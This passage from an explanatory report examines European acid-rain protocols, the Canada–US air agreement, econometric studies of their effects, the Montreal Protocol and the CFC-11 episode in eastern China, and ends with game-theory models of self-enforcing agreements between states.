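This kind of accounting supplies much of what the Trail Smelter tribunal spent years trying to establish, and it covers a whole continent. But it starts from the emissions that governments report themselves. In 2022, 47 of the convention's 51 parties submitted emission inventories, and experts filled the gaps with estimates. Fagerli and colleagues found that countries still define emissions of fine particles inconsistently, especially in smoke from home heating. Monitoring stations make it harder to cheat on a large scale. If a country reported that it had halved its sulphur emissions and the stations downwind recorded no change, its neighbours would have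 good reason to question the report.

### From a flat cut to critical loads

Parties to the 1979 convention promised to limit air pollution and, "as far as possible", to reduce it gradually, but the convention set no emission limits. Joining committed a government to very little, and nearly all of Europe joined, along with the United States and Canada. Binding limits came in later protocols, each of which a country could accept or refuse separately.

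| Agreement | In force | Main requirement | Some states that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Protocol (1985) | 1987 | Cut sulphur by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993 | Britain, the United States, Poland, Spain, Greece, Ireland, Portugal |
| Sofia Protocol (1988) | 1991 | Hold nitrogen oxides to 1987 levels from the end of 1994 | Portugal, Iceland, Turkey |
| Geneva Protocol (1991) | 1997 | For most parties, cut volatile organic compounds (vapours that help form smog) by 30 percent by 1999 | The United States, Canada and Portugal, which signed but did not ratify |
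| Oslo Protocol (1994) | 1998 | Keep sulphur below a separate ceiling for each country | The United States, Portugal, Turkey |
| Gothenburg Protocol (1999) | 2005 | Keep four pollutants below national ceilings | Poland, Russia |

Governments had different reasons for refusing the 30 percent cut. Britain said that the science was uncertain and that a 1980 baseline gave it no credit for the cuts it had made in the 1970s. It also had less to gain than most, since the prevailing wind carried much of its sulphur out to sea and towards Scandinavia. The United States had the same complaint about the baseline. Poland depended on coal and could not afford filters, and the poorer countries of western Europe expected to need more electricity. The Soviet Union did join. The protocol let a country cut either its total emissions or the sulphur crossing its borders by 30 percent, so the Soviet government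 could concentrate on plants near its western frontier.

A flat percentage cut is easy to negotiate and check, but it ignores where the pollution lands. The Oslo Protocol instead started from critical loads, the most acid deposition that each kind of ecosystem can take in the long run without harm. Scientists mapped these loads across Europe and express them in equivalents, a unit of acidity. If the soil around a lake can neutralise 300 equivalents per hectare each year and sulphur brings 400, the excess is 100 equivalents, or about 1.6 kilograms of sulphur per hectare. A lake on chalk might take several times as much acid as one on granite.

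The negotiators then used computer models to look for the cheapest set of national cuts that would close at least 60 percent of the gap between deposition and critical loads. Suppose country A can remove sulphur for €500 a tonne and a fifth of its emissions reach a sensitive lake, while country B can remove it for €300 a tonne but only a twentieth of its emissions reach the lake. Keeping a tonne out of the lake costs €2,500 in A and €6,000 in B, so A should cut first even though removing a tonne of sulphur costs more there.

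Under the resulting ceilings, Britain had to cut its emissions to 80 percent below 1980 levels by 2010, while Greece could emit more than it had in 1980. Several countries that had refused the flat cut accepted these terms. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2007) lists Greece, Ireland, Poland and Britain as having signed the Oslo Protocol but not the Helsinki one.

The Gothenburg Protocol extended the method to nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds. In 2012 its parties amended it to add fine particles and set percentage cuts from 2005 levels, to be met by 2020. The amendment took effect in October 2019. The United States, Canada, the EU and 24 EU members have approved it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate protocol*.

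Many of the countries still outside the Gothenburg Protocol are in eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. A paper in the records of the Council of the EU proposes a voluntary scheme for them, because mandatory rules on home heating, transport and farming "seem to face a lot of resistance in many countries". Poland never ratified the protocol either, but an EU directive required it to cut nitrogen oxides by 30 percent and ammonia by 1 percent, and it had made both cuts by 2021. The European Commission can take a member state that misses such a target to the EU's court, which can impose fines. The convention has only an Implementation Committee, which investigates failures and reports them to the other governments.

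Ten countries, including Denmark, Spain and Britain, exceeded their ammonia limits in 2020, while only Cyprus exceeded its sulphur limit. Some countries missed their targets narrowly. Gauss and colleagues show that Denmark had cut its ammonia emissions by 23.9 percent by 2021, just short of the required 24 percent. Lithuania had promised to cut nitrogen oxides by 48 percent but cut them by only 24 percent.

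### The agreement between Canada and the United States

In the 1980s about half of the acid rain in eastern Canada came from the United States, and much less crossed from Canada into the United States. The Reagan administration answered Canadian complaints by calling for more research. Canada began cutting its own emissions in 1985, which removed the argument that it was asking for cuts it would not make itself.

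In 1990 Congress passed a law to cut sulphur emissions from power plants, and in March 1991 the United States and Canada signed their Air Quality Agreement. The United States agreed to cut its annual sulphur dioxide emissions by about 10 million short tons from 1980 levels by 2000, which its new law already required. Canada accepted a national cap of 3.2 million tonnes. Each country also took on the procedural duties of the no-harm principle, agreeing to assess projects likely to cause significant air pollution across the border and to notify and consult the other country about them.

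Between 1990 and 2020, sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about nine-tenths in the United States and nearly four-fifths in Canada. The agreement explains little of the American decline, because the domestic law came first. Canadian pressure may have helped to pass that law, but so did the governors of New England and New York, whose states' lakes were acidifying.

### What happened to emissions

European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by 80 percent since the 1990s and those of nitrogen by 50 percent, according to Syke, Finland's environment institute. The EU's 27 members cut sulphur dioxide by more than 90 percent between 1990 and 2023 and nitrogen oxides by well over half, but ammonia by only about a third. Nineteen of them met all their targets for five pollutants in 2023, and the other eight most often missed the ammonia target (MLex, *Ammonia emissions remain EU weak spot in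 pollution targets, EEA says*, 2025).

The share of the ecosystem area covered by EMEP where acid deposition exceeded critical loads fell from 14.1 percent in 2000 to 3.6 percent in 2020. The share where nitrogen deposition exceeded critical loads for eutrophication (over-fertilisation) fell only from 76.0 to 61.2 percent, so most of Europe's natural land still receives more nitrogen than it can tolerate.

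Sulphur emissions also fell for reasons other than treaties. Britain's newly privatised electricity companies switched from coal to North Sea gas in the 1990s because gas plants were cheaper to build and run. Heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989. France opened dozens of nuclear reactors in the 1980s, which it had ordered to reduce its dependence on imported oil, and its sulphur emissions fell by more than half in that decade. American power companies met much of their new legal requirement by burning cheap low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. The EU passed a law on large power plants in 1988 that bound its members whether or not they had joined the Helsinki Protocol.

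A simple count of compliance can be misleading. Britain, for example, never joined the Helsinki Protocol, but by 1993 it had cut its sulphur emissions by more than the 30 percent the protocol required.

### Whether the treaties caused the falls

A government that already plans to close its coal plants loses nothing by promising to cut sulphur, so the governments that sign may be those whose emissions would have fallen anyway, which economists call self-selection. Comparing countries that ratified with those that did not would then make a useless treaty look effective.

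Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, studied what drove the cuts in 25 European countries. They separated the cuts that the protocols required from voluntary cuts beyond them. If a country's sulphur emissions fell from 100 units in 1980 to 55 in 1990, the protocol required a cut of 30 and the other 15 were voluntary. The 1994 version by Murdoch and Sandler, which covered 26 countries from 1980 to 1990, related the voluntary cuts to income, political freedom, the share of a country's pollution that landed on its own soil, and its neighbours' cuts. Richer and freer countries cut more sulphur. A country cut less when its neighbours cut more, which is evidence of free riding. The model worked less well for nitrogen oxides, probably because a government cannot decide how much each driver emits.

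This explains which countries did more, but not what would have happened without the treaty, since all of the countries belonged to the convention. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) addressed that question by comparing countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol with those that did not. It used data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and adjusted for self-selection. Countries that ratified cut their emissions significantly, but the paper found that the protocol itself had "no discernible effect".

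Aakvik and Tjøtta applied a method called difference-in-differences to a longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. Suppose emissions in ratifying countries fell by 5 percent a year before a protocol and 8 percent a year after it, while emissions in other countries fell by 2 percent a year before and 3 percent after. The decline sped up by 3 percentage points in the first group and 1 in the second, so the protocol's estimated effect is the difference, 2 percentage points a year.

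In a 2007 working paper, Aakvik and Tjøtta estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced sulphur emissions by about 3 percent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4 percent. The journal version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (2011), found no significant effect of either. The published model let each country's emissions follow their own curved path over time. This deals with self-selection, because a decline that was already under way is not counted as an effect of the treaty. But a treaty that works slowly also bends the path downwards, so its effect can be mistaken for part of the country's own trend.

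Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, encountered the same problem when repeating their approach and concluded that these trends were the main reason for the null result. Isaksen's own study compared each country that ratified with a weighted mixture of other countries whose emissions had followed the same path before the treaty. Norway, for example, might be compared with a mixture of 60 percent Australia and 40 percent Japan. The estimated effect is the difference between the country's emissions and the mixture's after the treaty. The data covered the whole world from 1970 to 2008, but Isaksen left out Germany, Poland and the countries of the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, because the end of communism would have obscured any effect of a treaty there.

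By this method, sulphur emissions under the Helsinki Protocol were 23 percent below the comparison after five years and 22 percent below it after ten. The corresponding figures were 11 and 18 percent for nitrogen oxides under the Sofia Protocol, and 15 and 20 percent for volatile organic compounds under the Geneva Protocol.

The sulphur result depends on the start year. Isaksen measured the effect from 1980, the protocol's baseline year, reasoning that governments began cutting emissions as soon as they expected an agreement. If the effect is measured from 1987, when the protocol came into force, the estimate is small and statistically insignificant. Either choice can be defended. Negotiations began before 1980, but so did France's reactor programme, and Sweden, Finland, Belgium and Switzerland were also opening reactors in those years. All five countries ratified the protocol. A mixture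 of countries chosen to match their emissions before 1980 cannot fully account for power stations that opened later, so the 23 percent estimate probably includes some of the effect of nuclear power.

The evidence on nitrogen oxides is more consistent, although the Sofia Protocol required much less. Isaksen cites a 2005 study of 23 European countries by Bratberg and colleagues, which found that emissions fell about 2.1 percent a year faster in those that ratified the protocol. Over five years, this comes to roughly Isaksen's 11 percent. Helen Naughton's 2010 study of 16 countries also found an effect for nitrogen oxides but none for sulphur.

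Taken together, the studies make it hard to credit the Helsinki Protocol's signature and ratification with much of the fall in sulphur. The Oslo Protocol fares little better. Finus and Tjøtta, in another study that Isaksen reviews, calculated how far each country would have cut in its own interest given what the others were doing, and found that the protocol's targets were very close to that. (Formal models of the acid rain problem use the same benchmark.)

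### The reply to the sceptics

Defenders of the convention argue that these studies miss its effect because it changed what governments wanted, mostly before anyone ratified a protocol. Their best example is West Germany, which resisted strict controls until 1982, when its scientists were reporting that the country's own forests were dying. It then became one of the strongest supporters of a 30 percent cut and ordered its power stations to fit filters. Shared research under the convention helped persuade governments that acid rain was a threat at home as well as in Scandinavia.

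The political scientist Marc Levy called a second mechanism "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display the betting at a racecourse. Governments published their emissions side by side and could see who was lagging. Britain had to defend its record repeatedly at meetings, even though it had not joined the Helsinki Protocol.

If this is right, comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers will understate what the convention achieved. Britain and Poland took part in the same monitoring, read the same reports and faced the same questions, so they are a poor guide to what Europe would have done without any of it. But an influence on every country at once is nearly impossible to test. West Germany, for example, might have acted on its dying forests without the convention, because German scientists and newspapers raised the alarm.

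The reply's point about the Oslo Protocol does not depend on guessing about motives. Negotiators could not have calculated a separate ceiling for each country without EMEP's figures on where each country's sulphur landed, and those ceilings brought in countries that had refused a flat cut. Shared measurement therefore changed the agreement states could reach, whether or not it changed their emissions.

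Measuring emissions isn't enough to ensure that governments cut them. The same governments have the same kind of data for ammonia, but they have cut it far less because it comes from farms. Ammonia now travels less far, since there is less sulphur and nitrogen oxide in the air for it to combine with. Fagerli and colleagues found that in about half of the countries in EMEP's area, a significantly growing share of reduced nitrogen, most of it from ammonia, falls back on the country that emitted it. Governments therefore have more of a domestic reason to act than they did in 1990, but farmers are a well-organised lobby and the damage is mostly to meadows and heaths.

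### The revision of 2025 and 2026

The parties decided in 2023 to revise the Gothenburg Protocol again. At a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they agreed on a framework for calculating new national targets, with the aim of halving damage to health and ecosystems by 2040 compared with 2015. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that the parties did not settle whether the ecosystem aim applies to the most sensitive ecosystems or to those of medium sensitivity. Halving damage to the most sensitive ones would require much larger cuts in ammonia.

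Britain wanted the technical rules on farming to be voluntary guidance, while other delegations wanted to keep them as a formal annex with clear and enforceable standards. At the meeting, the United States did not dispute that methane helps form ground-level ozone, but it declined to endorse the link between methane and climate change that most delegations wanted to highlight. Several governments pointed to the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary promise to cut global methane emissions by 30 percent from 2020 levels by 2030, while campaigners and researchers asked for binding limits.

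The convention's governing body is due to meet again in Geneva on 7–10 December 2026, according to a UN timetable. AirClim, a Swedish environmental group, expects no agreement on the revised protocol before the end of 2027, and possibly not until 2028.

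## The ozone treaty and atmospheric monitoring

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Every country has joined it. Its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, recalls Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration in its preamble. But the protocol sets each state a limit in tonnes, so a government that wants a neighbour to cut these gases does not have to prove that they have harmed it. Like the acid rain agreements, the protocol offers victims no compensation.

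Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, so air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone, destroying thousands of molecules in this way. The loss is worst over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, explains that a ring of wind there traps very cold air, and clouds form whose particles speed up the reactions. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops. CFCs last long enough to mix around the whole world, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released.

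### How the protocol works

The protocol controls production and consumption because governments can count what leaves a factory or passes through customs, but cannot measure what leaks from every old refrigerator. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8. It also imports 2,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 4,000 tonnes of it. Its consumption is 10,000 + 4,000 + 2,000 − 4,000, or 12,000 weighted tonnes. To halve that, it can cut whichever gases are cheapest to replace. Gas that a factory uses up as raw material for other chemicals does not count.

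The original cuts were modest, but the parties soon went much further:

| Gases | Decision | Richer states | Poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by mid-1998 | Same steps ten years later |
| CFCs | London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| CFCs | Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 2010 |
| HCFCs, the first replacements | Montreal, 2007 | Phase-out by 2020, except for some servicing | Phase-out by 2030, except for some servicing |
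| HFCs, the next replacements | Kigali, 2016 | 85 percent cut by 2036 | 80 percent cut by 2045 or 85 percent by 2047 |

The parties could move this quickly because of an unusual voting rule. Once a gas is in the treaty, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on it, provided that most of the richer states and most of the poorer ones agree. The change, called an adjustment, takes effect about six months after the parties receive notice. It binds even states that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice, the parties have decided by consensus. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

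Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled gases per person got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which richer states pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries, chiefly China and India, joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

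The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Parties had to stop importing the controlled gases from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and from 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when they calculated their own consumption. The import ban later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, which was a serious threat to a country with an export industry. Non-parties that could show they were following the rules were exempt. The parties rarely had to use the ban, which fits the theory of how trade penalties can hold a coalition together.

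An Implementation Committee of ten parties first works out a plan with any state that misses its targets. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member. Russia, the main early case, warned in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted its exports and made foreign aid depend on progress. Russia objected to the restrictions but co-operated, and it closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000 with money from donor governments.

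### Why joining paid

The United States had a good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the protocol's cuts would be worth to Americans up to the year 2165, in 1985 dollars:

| Who makes the cuts | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All parties to the protocol | About $3.6 trillion | $21 billion |
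| The United States alone | About $1.4 trillion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimate covers nearly two centuries, so it depends heavily on the value given to future lives. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit tenfold, acting alone would still have brought the United States about $140 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. The table also shows why American negotiators wanted other countries to make cuts too. Those cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States, at no cost to it. A 1987 study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers had already found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, which helped overcome opposition to the treaty within the Reagan administration.

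China and India had much less reason to join. They had released few CFCs and wanted refrigerators for hundreds of millions of homes. Skin cancer is much rarer among people with darker skin, and a poor country has more urgent uses for its money than preventing illness several decades later. The extra time and the Fund mattered because they improved the terms for states that could otherwise have gained by staying out.

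The chemical companies' interests shifted too. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, though they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. In 1986 the US industry's lobby group accepted the need for some international limits. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request that the company stop making CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

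Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company saw a chance to sell more expensive substitutes in a market that regulation would create. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history of the ozone negotiations, put more weight on the effects of the treaty itself. Once companies knew that limits were coming, they found replacements faster than anyone had predicted, and expert panels reported the results to governments, which could then vote for deeper cuts. Parson's account fits the dates better, because DuPont still opposed a phase-out six months after governments signed the treaty, which would be odd for a company that already had profitable substitutes ready. But the prospect of a new market must have made it much easier for DuPont to change its policy.

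### The CFC-11 episode

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors of its own, and governments report their own production. Scientists measuring CFC-11 at remote sites provided, by accident, the best test of whether anyone could detect cheating.

Scientists can calculate emissions of a long-lived gas from how fast its concentration changes. Natural processes remove about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). In round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes, these processes remove 100,000 tonnes a year. If old foam and refrigerators leak 54,000 tonnes, the total should fall by 46,000. If it falls by only 33,000, emissions must have been 67,000 tonnes, 13,000 more than expected.

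In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes since 2012, give or take 5,000, or about 25 percent. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north. They warned that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. But they could not explain the rest by leaks from old equipment, and they concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

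Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that this was "rogue production" and would threaten the ozone layer's recovery if it continued. EFCTC, a European industry association, replied that the extra gas added only about 1 percent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would have no significant effect on recovery. But failure to stop a few thousand tonnes of illegal production would have put the treaty at risk regardless of the effect on the ozone layer, because other states would have had less reason to pay for substitutes.

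Two stations downwind of China recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over. One is at Gosan, on a South Korean island, and the other is on Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that the spikes grew after 2012, while measurements outside Asia showed signs of declining emissions. The researchers explain in Dialogue Earth that they then used weather data in computer models to work out where the plumes had come from.

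In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest might have come from other parts of China or from countries where no station was close enough to detect it. Part of it might also be an error in the global estimate.

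The measurements could not show which factories, or even which industry, the emissions came from. *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes the agency's 2018 investigation, which found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese makers of insulating foam. Companies told its investigators that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

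China inspected foam factories, closed some illegal plants and promised tighter controls, although it reported finding little CFC-11 compared with what the stations had detected. Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China also returned to roughly their earlier level. Scientists reported both declines in 2021.

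The parties never formally found China in breach. The protocol limits how much a country produces, so a country exceeds its limit if private companies secretly make enough CFC-11, however careful its inspectors were. This rule is stricter than the due diligence that customary law requires, but in practice the other parties asked for information and let China deal with the factories. Emissions fell sharply soon after the first reports, which suggests that the exposure worked. However, China had its own interest in closing illegal plants, some of which were undercutting companies that obeyed the law, and the effect of foreign pressure is hard to separate from that interest.

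The illegally produced CFC-11 will keep leaking for decades because foam traps most of the gas used to make it. Scientists estimated that by the start of 2020 the unexpected production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock of CFC-11 yet to escape. The range is wide because much of the production remains unexplained.

Detection was also slow and depended on luck. Emissions began to rise after 2012, but nobody published the finding until 2018. If the factories had been in a region without downwind stations, scientists would have seen the global rise but might never have located its source. The episode exposed weaknesses in the networks that detect regional emissions (The Conversation, 2019).

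Governments have been slow to fix this. In 2025 they set aside $100,000 to prepare for possible new stations. They met in Kigali in November 2026 but made no decision because they could not agree on how host countries would run the stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Existing measurements are also at risk. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

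### How far the ozone layer has recovered

A scientific panel assesses the ozone layer every four years, and the full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO also reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared.

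The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because weather affects it so much. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, covering an average of 25 million square kilometres during its peak season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds, and cites an estimate that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

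The treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, told the November meeting that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Such totals are based mainly on governments' own reports, which did not include the CFC-11 made in China. But the decline in atmospheric chlorine independently confirms that the phase-out is real.

As with sulphur, it is harder to tell how much of this the treaty caused. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues let CFC production grow by 3 percent a year without any controls, and two-thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065. The simulation probably exaggerates the treaty's effect, because the EPA's figures suggest that the United States would have cut its production anyway. Murdoch and Sandler, who also studied the sulphur cuts, argued in 1997 that by 1989 many countries had cut their CFC emissions further than the protocol required,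 which suggested that they were following their own interests.

Their data end before the phase-out, however, and in 1989 companies already expected stricter limits. The foam factories in China, by contrast, are good evidence that the ban was still holding back production that would otherwise have been profitable. More than 20 years after the treaty was signed, CFC-11 was cheap enough for companies to break the law to use it.

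The largest remaining problem may be the legal exemption for feedstock, under which factory leaks can delay the ozone layer's recovery without any country exceeding its limits. Negotiators exempted feedstock because they assumed that very little of it would escape. Reimann (2026) estimates that leakage is typically 3.6 percent of production, compared with the usual assumption of 0.5 percent, and the use of feedstock is growing. If this continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later than expected, with a range of six to 11 years. According to MIT, total emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals would then stop falling around 2045.

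### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty helped create a new spillover. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs under the same system.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by October 2026. Richer states began cutting HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries took on limits in 2024, and a smaller group, including India and several hot Gulf countries, will start in 2028. From 2033, parties may not trade HFCs with countries outside the amendment. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. That is only one year of decline, and the largest cuts are still to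 come.

Without the amendment, HFC emissions were on course to grow from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Funding is tighter than it was for CFCs. An expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. This is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat called the package adequate.

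Reporting is also a problem for HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases under the treaty. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical feedstock, also produce HFC-23 and are supposed to destroy it, but stations measure more of it in the air than governments' reported emissions would account for. In November 2026 the parties asked their scientists for more analysis and encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily. That response was mild, given that a similar discrepancy exposed the illegal CFC-11.

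### Whether the treaty is a model

IISD notes that many people regard the protocol as "the most effective environmental treaty in history", and governments and campaigners often recommend it as a model for other problems. Other treaties could easily copy its procedures for tightening limits by vote, paying poorer members to comply and restricting trade with outsiders. It is unclear whether these procedures would work as well where the circumstances were less favourable.

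A few large companies made CFCs, so governments could control nearly all of the supply by regulating several dozen factories. CFCs have no significant natural source and persist for decades, so an unexpected rise in their atmospheric concentration is good evidence that someone is releasing them. By contrast, almost everyone emits carbon dioxide, and plants, soils and oceans release and absorb far more of it each year than people do, which makes one country's cheating much harder to detect.

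In Parson's account, the treaty did much to bring about substitutes for CFCs, because companies had little reason to invest in expensive alternatives until they knew their competitors would have to switch too. A treaty can therefore create some of the conditions for its own success. But CFCs were a small part of the economy, and replacing them did not require people to give up refrigeration.

For the no-harm principle, the most important feature of the ozone case is that the danger was shared. A government that cut CFCs protected its own citizens from skin damage, and for the United States that benefit alone was worth many times the cost. An upstream state that pollutes a river gets no such benefit from stopping. The protocol is therefore strong evidence that states will limit a spillover that also harms them, but much weaker evidence that they will limit one that harms only foreigners. The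 Fund comes closest to testing the harder case, because it paid poorer states to accept limits that would otherwise have cost them more than they gained.

In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States refused to ratify. He used estimates that Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Later research has raised most estimates of climate damage, so the benefit figure is probably too low. Even so, the contrast with the EPA's numbers for CFCs largely explains why the United States led the ozone treaty but abandoned Kyoto.

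The parties have also tried to extend the protocol themselves, with mixed results. They added HFCs, which were a good fit because the same industry made them and many of their uses had substitutes. Nitrous oxide, which destroys ozone and warms the climate, was a poorer fit because most human emissions come from fertilised soil and manure. In July 2026 a proposal to bring it under the protocol failed for lack of consensus, according to the trade publication Refindustry. The parties had the same voting rules, expert panels and Fund as for HFCs, but this time the main source was farming, which has also been the hardest source of acid rain to control.

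## Models and experiments on agreements without an enforcer

The ozone treaty offered its richest members a large benefit at home, paid its poorer members and threatened outsiders with a trade ban. Because it did all three at once, its history cannot show how much each mattered. Economists can examine such features separately using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have tested some of the predictions on students and, more recently, on AI systems. The models assume that, as with states, nobody can force a party to keep its word, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing.

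### Two holders who harm each other

Suppose two countries each have a smelter whose smoke drifts onto the other's fields. Every year each government decides whether to make its smelter run filters. If both do, each gets a payoff of 3, called R for restraint. If neither does, each gets 1, called P, the payoff for mutual harm. If only one does, that government gets 0 and the other gets 5, called T for temptation.

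In a single year, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by polluting, whatever the other does, so both pollute and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither polluted.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose each government requires filters until it discovers that the other has cheated, then permanently stops requiring them. Discovery takes L years. Governments also value later payoffs less than current ones. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next year, so a government with a δ of 0.9 values 10 units next year as much as 9 now.

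A cheater gets T for L years and P in every year after that, while a government that keeps the agreement gets R every year. Expressed as a discounted yearly average, keeping the agreement is worth R, and cheating is worth T(1 − δ^L) + P × δ^L. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating is discovered after one year, δ must be at least 0.5, and even a fairly short-sighted government will keep the agreement. If discovery takes four years, δ⁴ must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84. If it takes six years, about as long as scientists took to report the illegal CFC-11, δ must be at least 0.89.

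Uncertainty about whether the relationship will continue has the same effect as impatience. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that it will end, because a government falls or a smelter closes, a δ of 0.95 shrinks to 0.855, which is barely enough for a four-year delay. If both governments know which year will be the last, the agreement unravels. Neither has a reason to restrain itself in the final year, so neither has any future cooperation to protect in the year before, and so on back to the start.

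Permanent retaliation is also hard to believe in. Once both countries are polluting again, both would gain by forgiving each other and cooperating again, and a government that expects forgiveness is less deterred from cheating. Milder retaliation works only if governments are more patient. If cheating is discovered after one year and the neighbour then pollutes for only one year, the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 next year, so any government that discounts the future at all gains by cheating. Two years of retaliation are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62.

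### Harm that runs one way

This reasoning applies only if the affected state has some restraint of its own to withdraw. A country downstream on a polluted river has none, because its own pollution doesn't flow back upstream. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, draws the same distinction between climate change, where every country can respond to others' emissions by raising its own, and biodiversity loss. Tropical countries bear most of the cost of keeping their forests, while much of the benefit goes to richer countries elsewhere.

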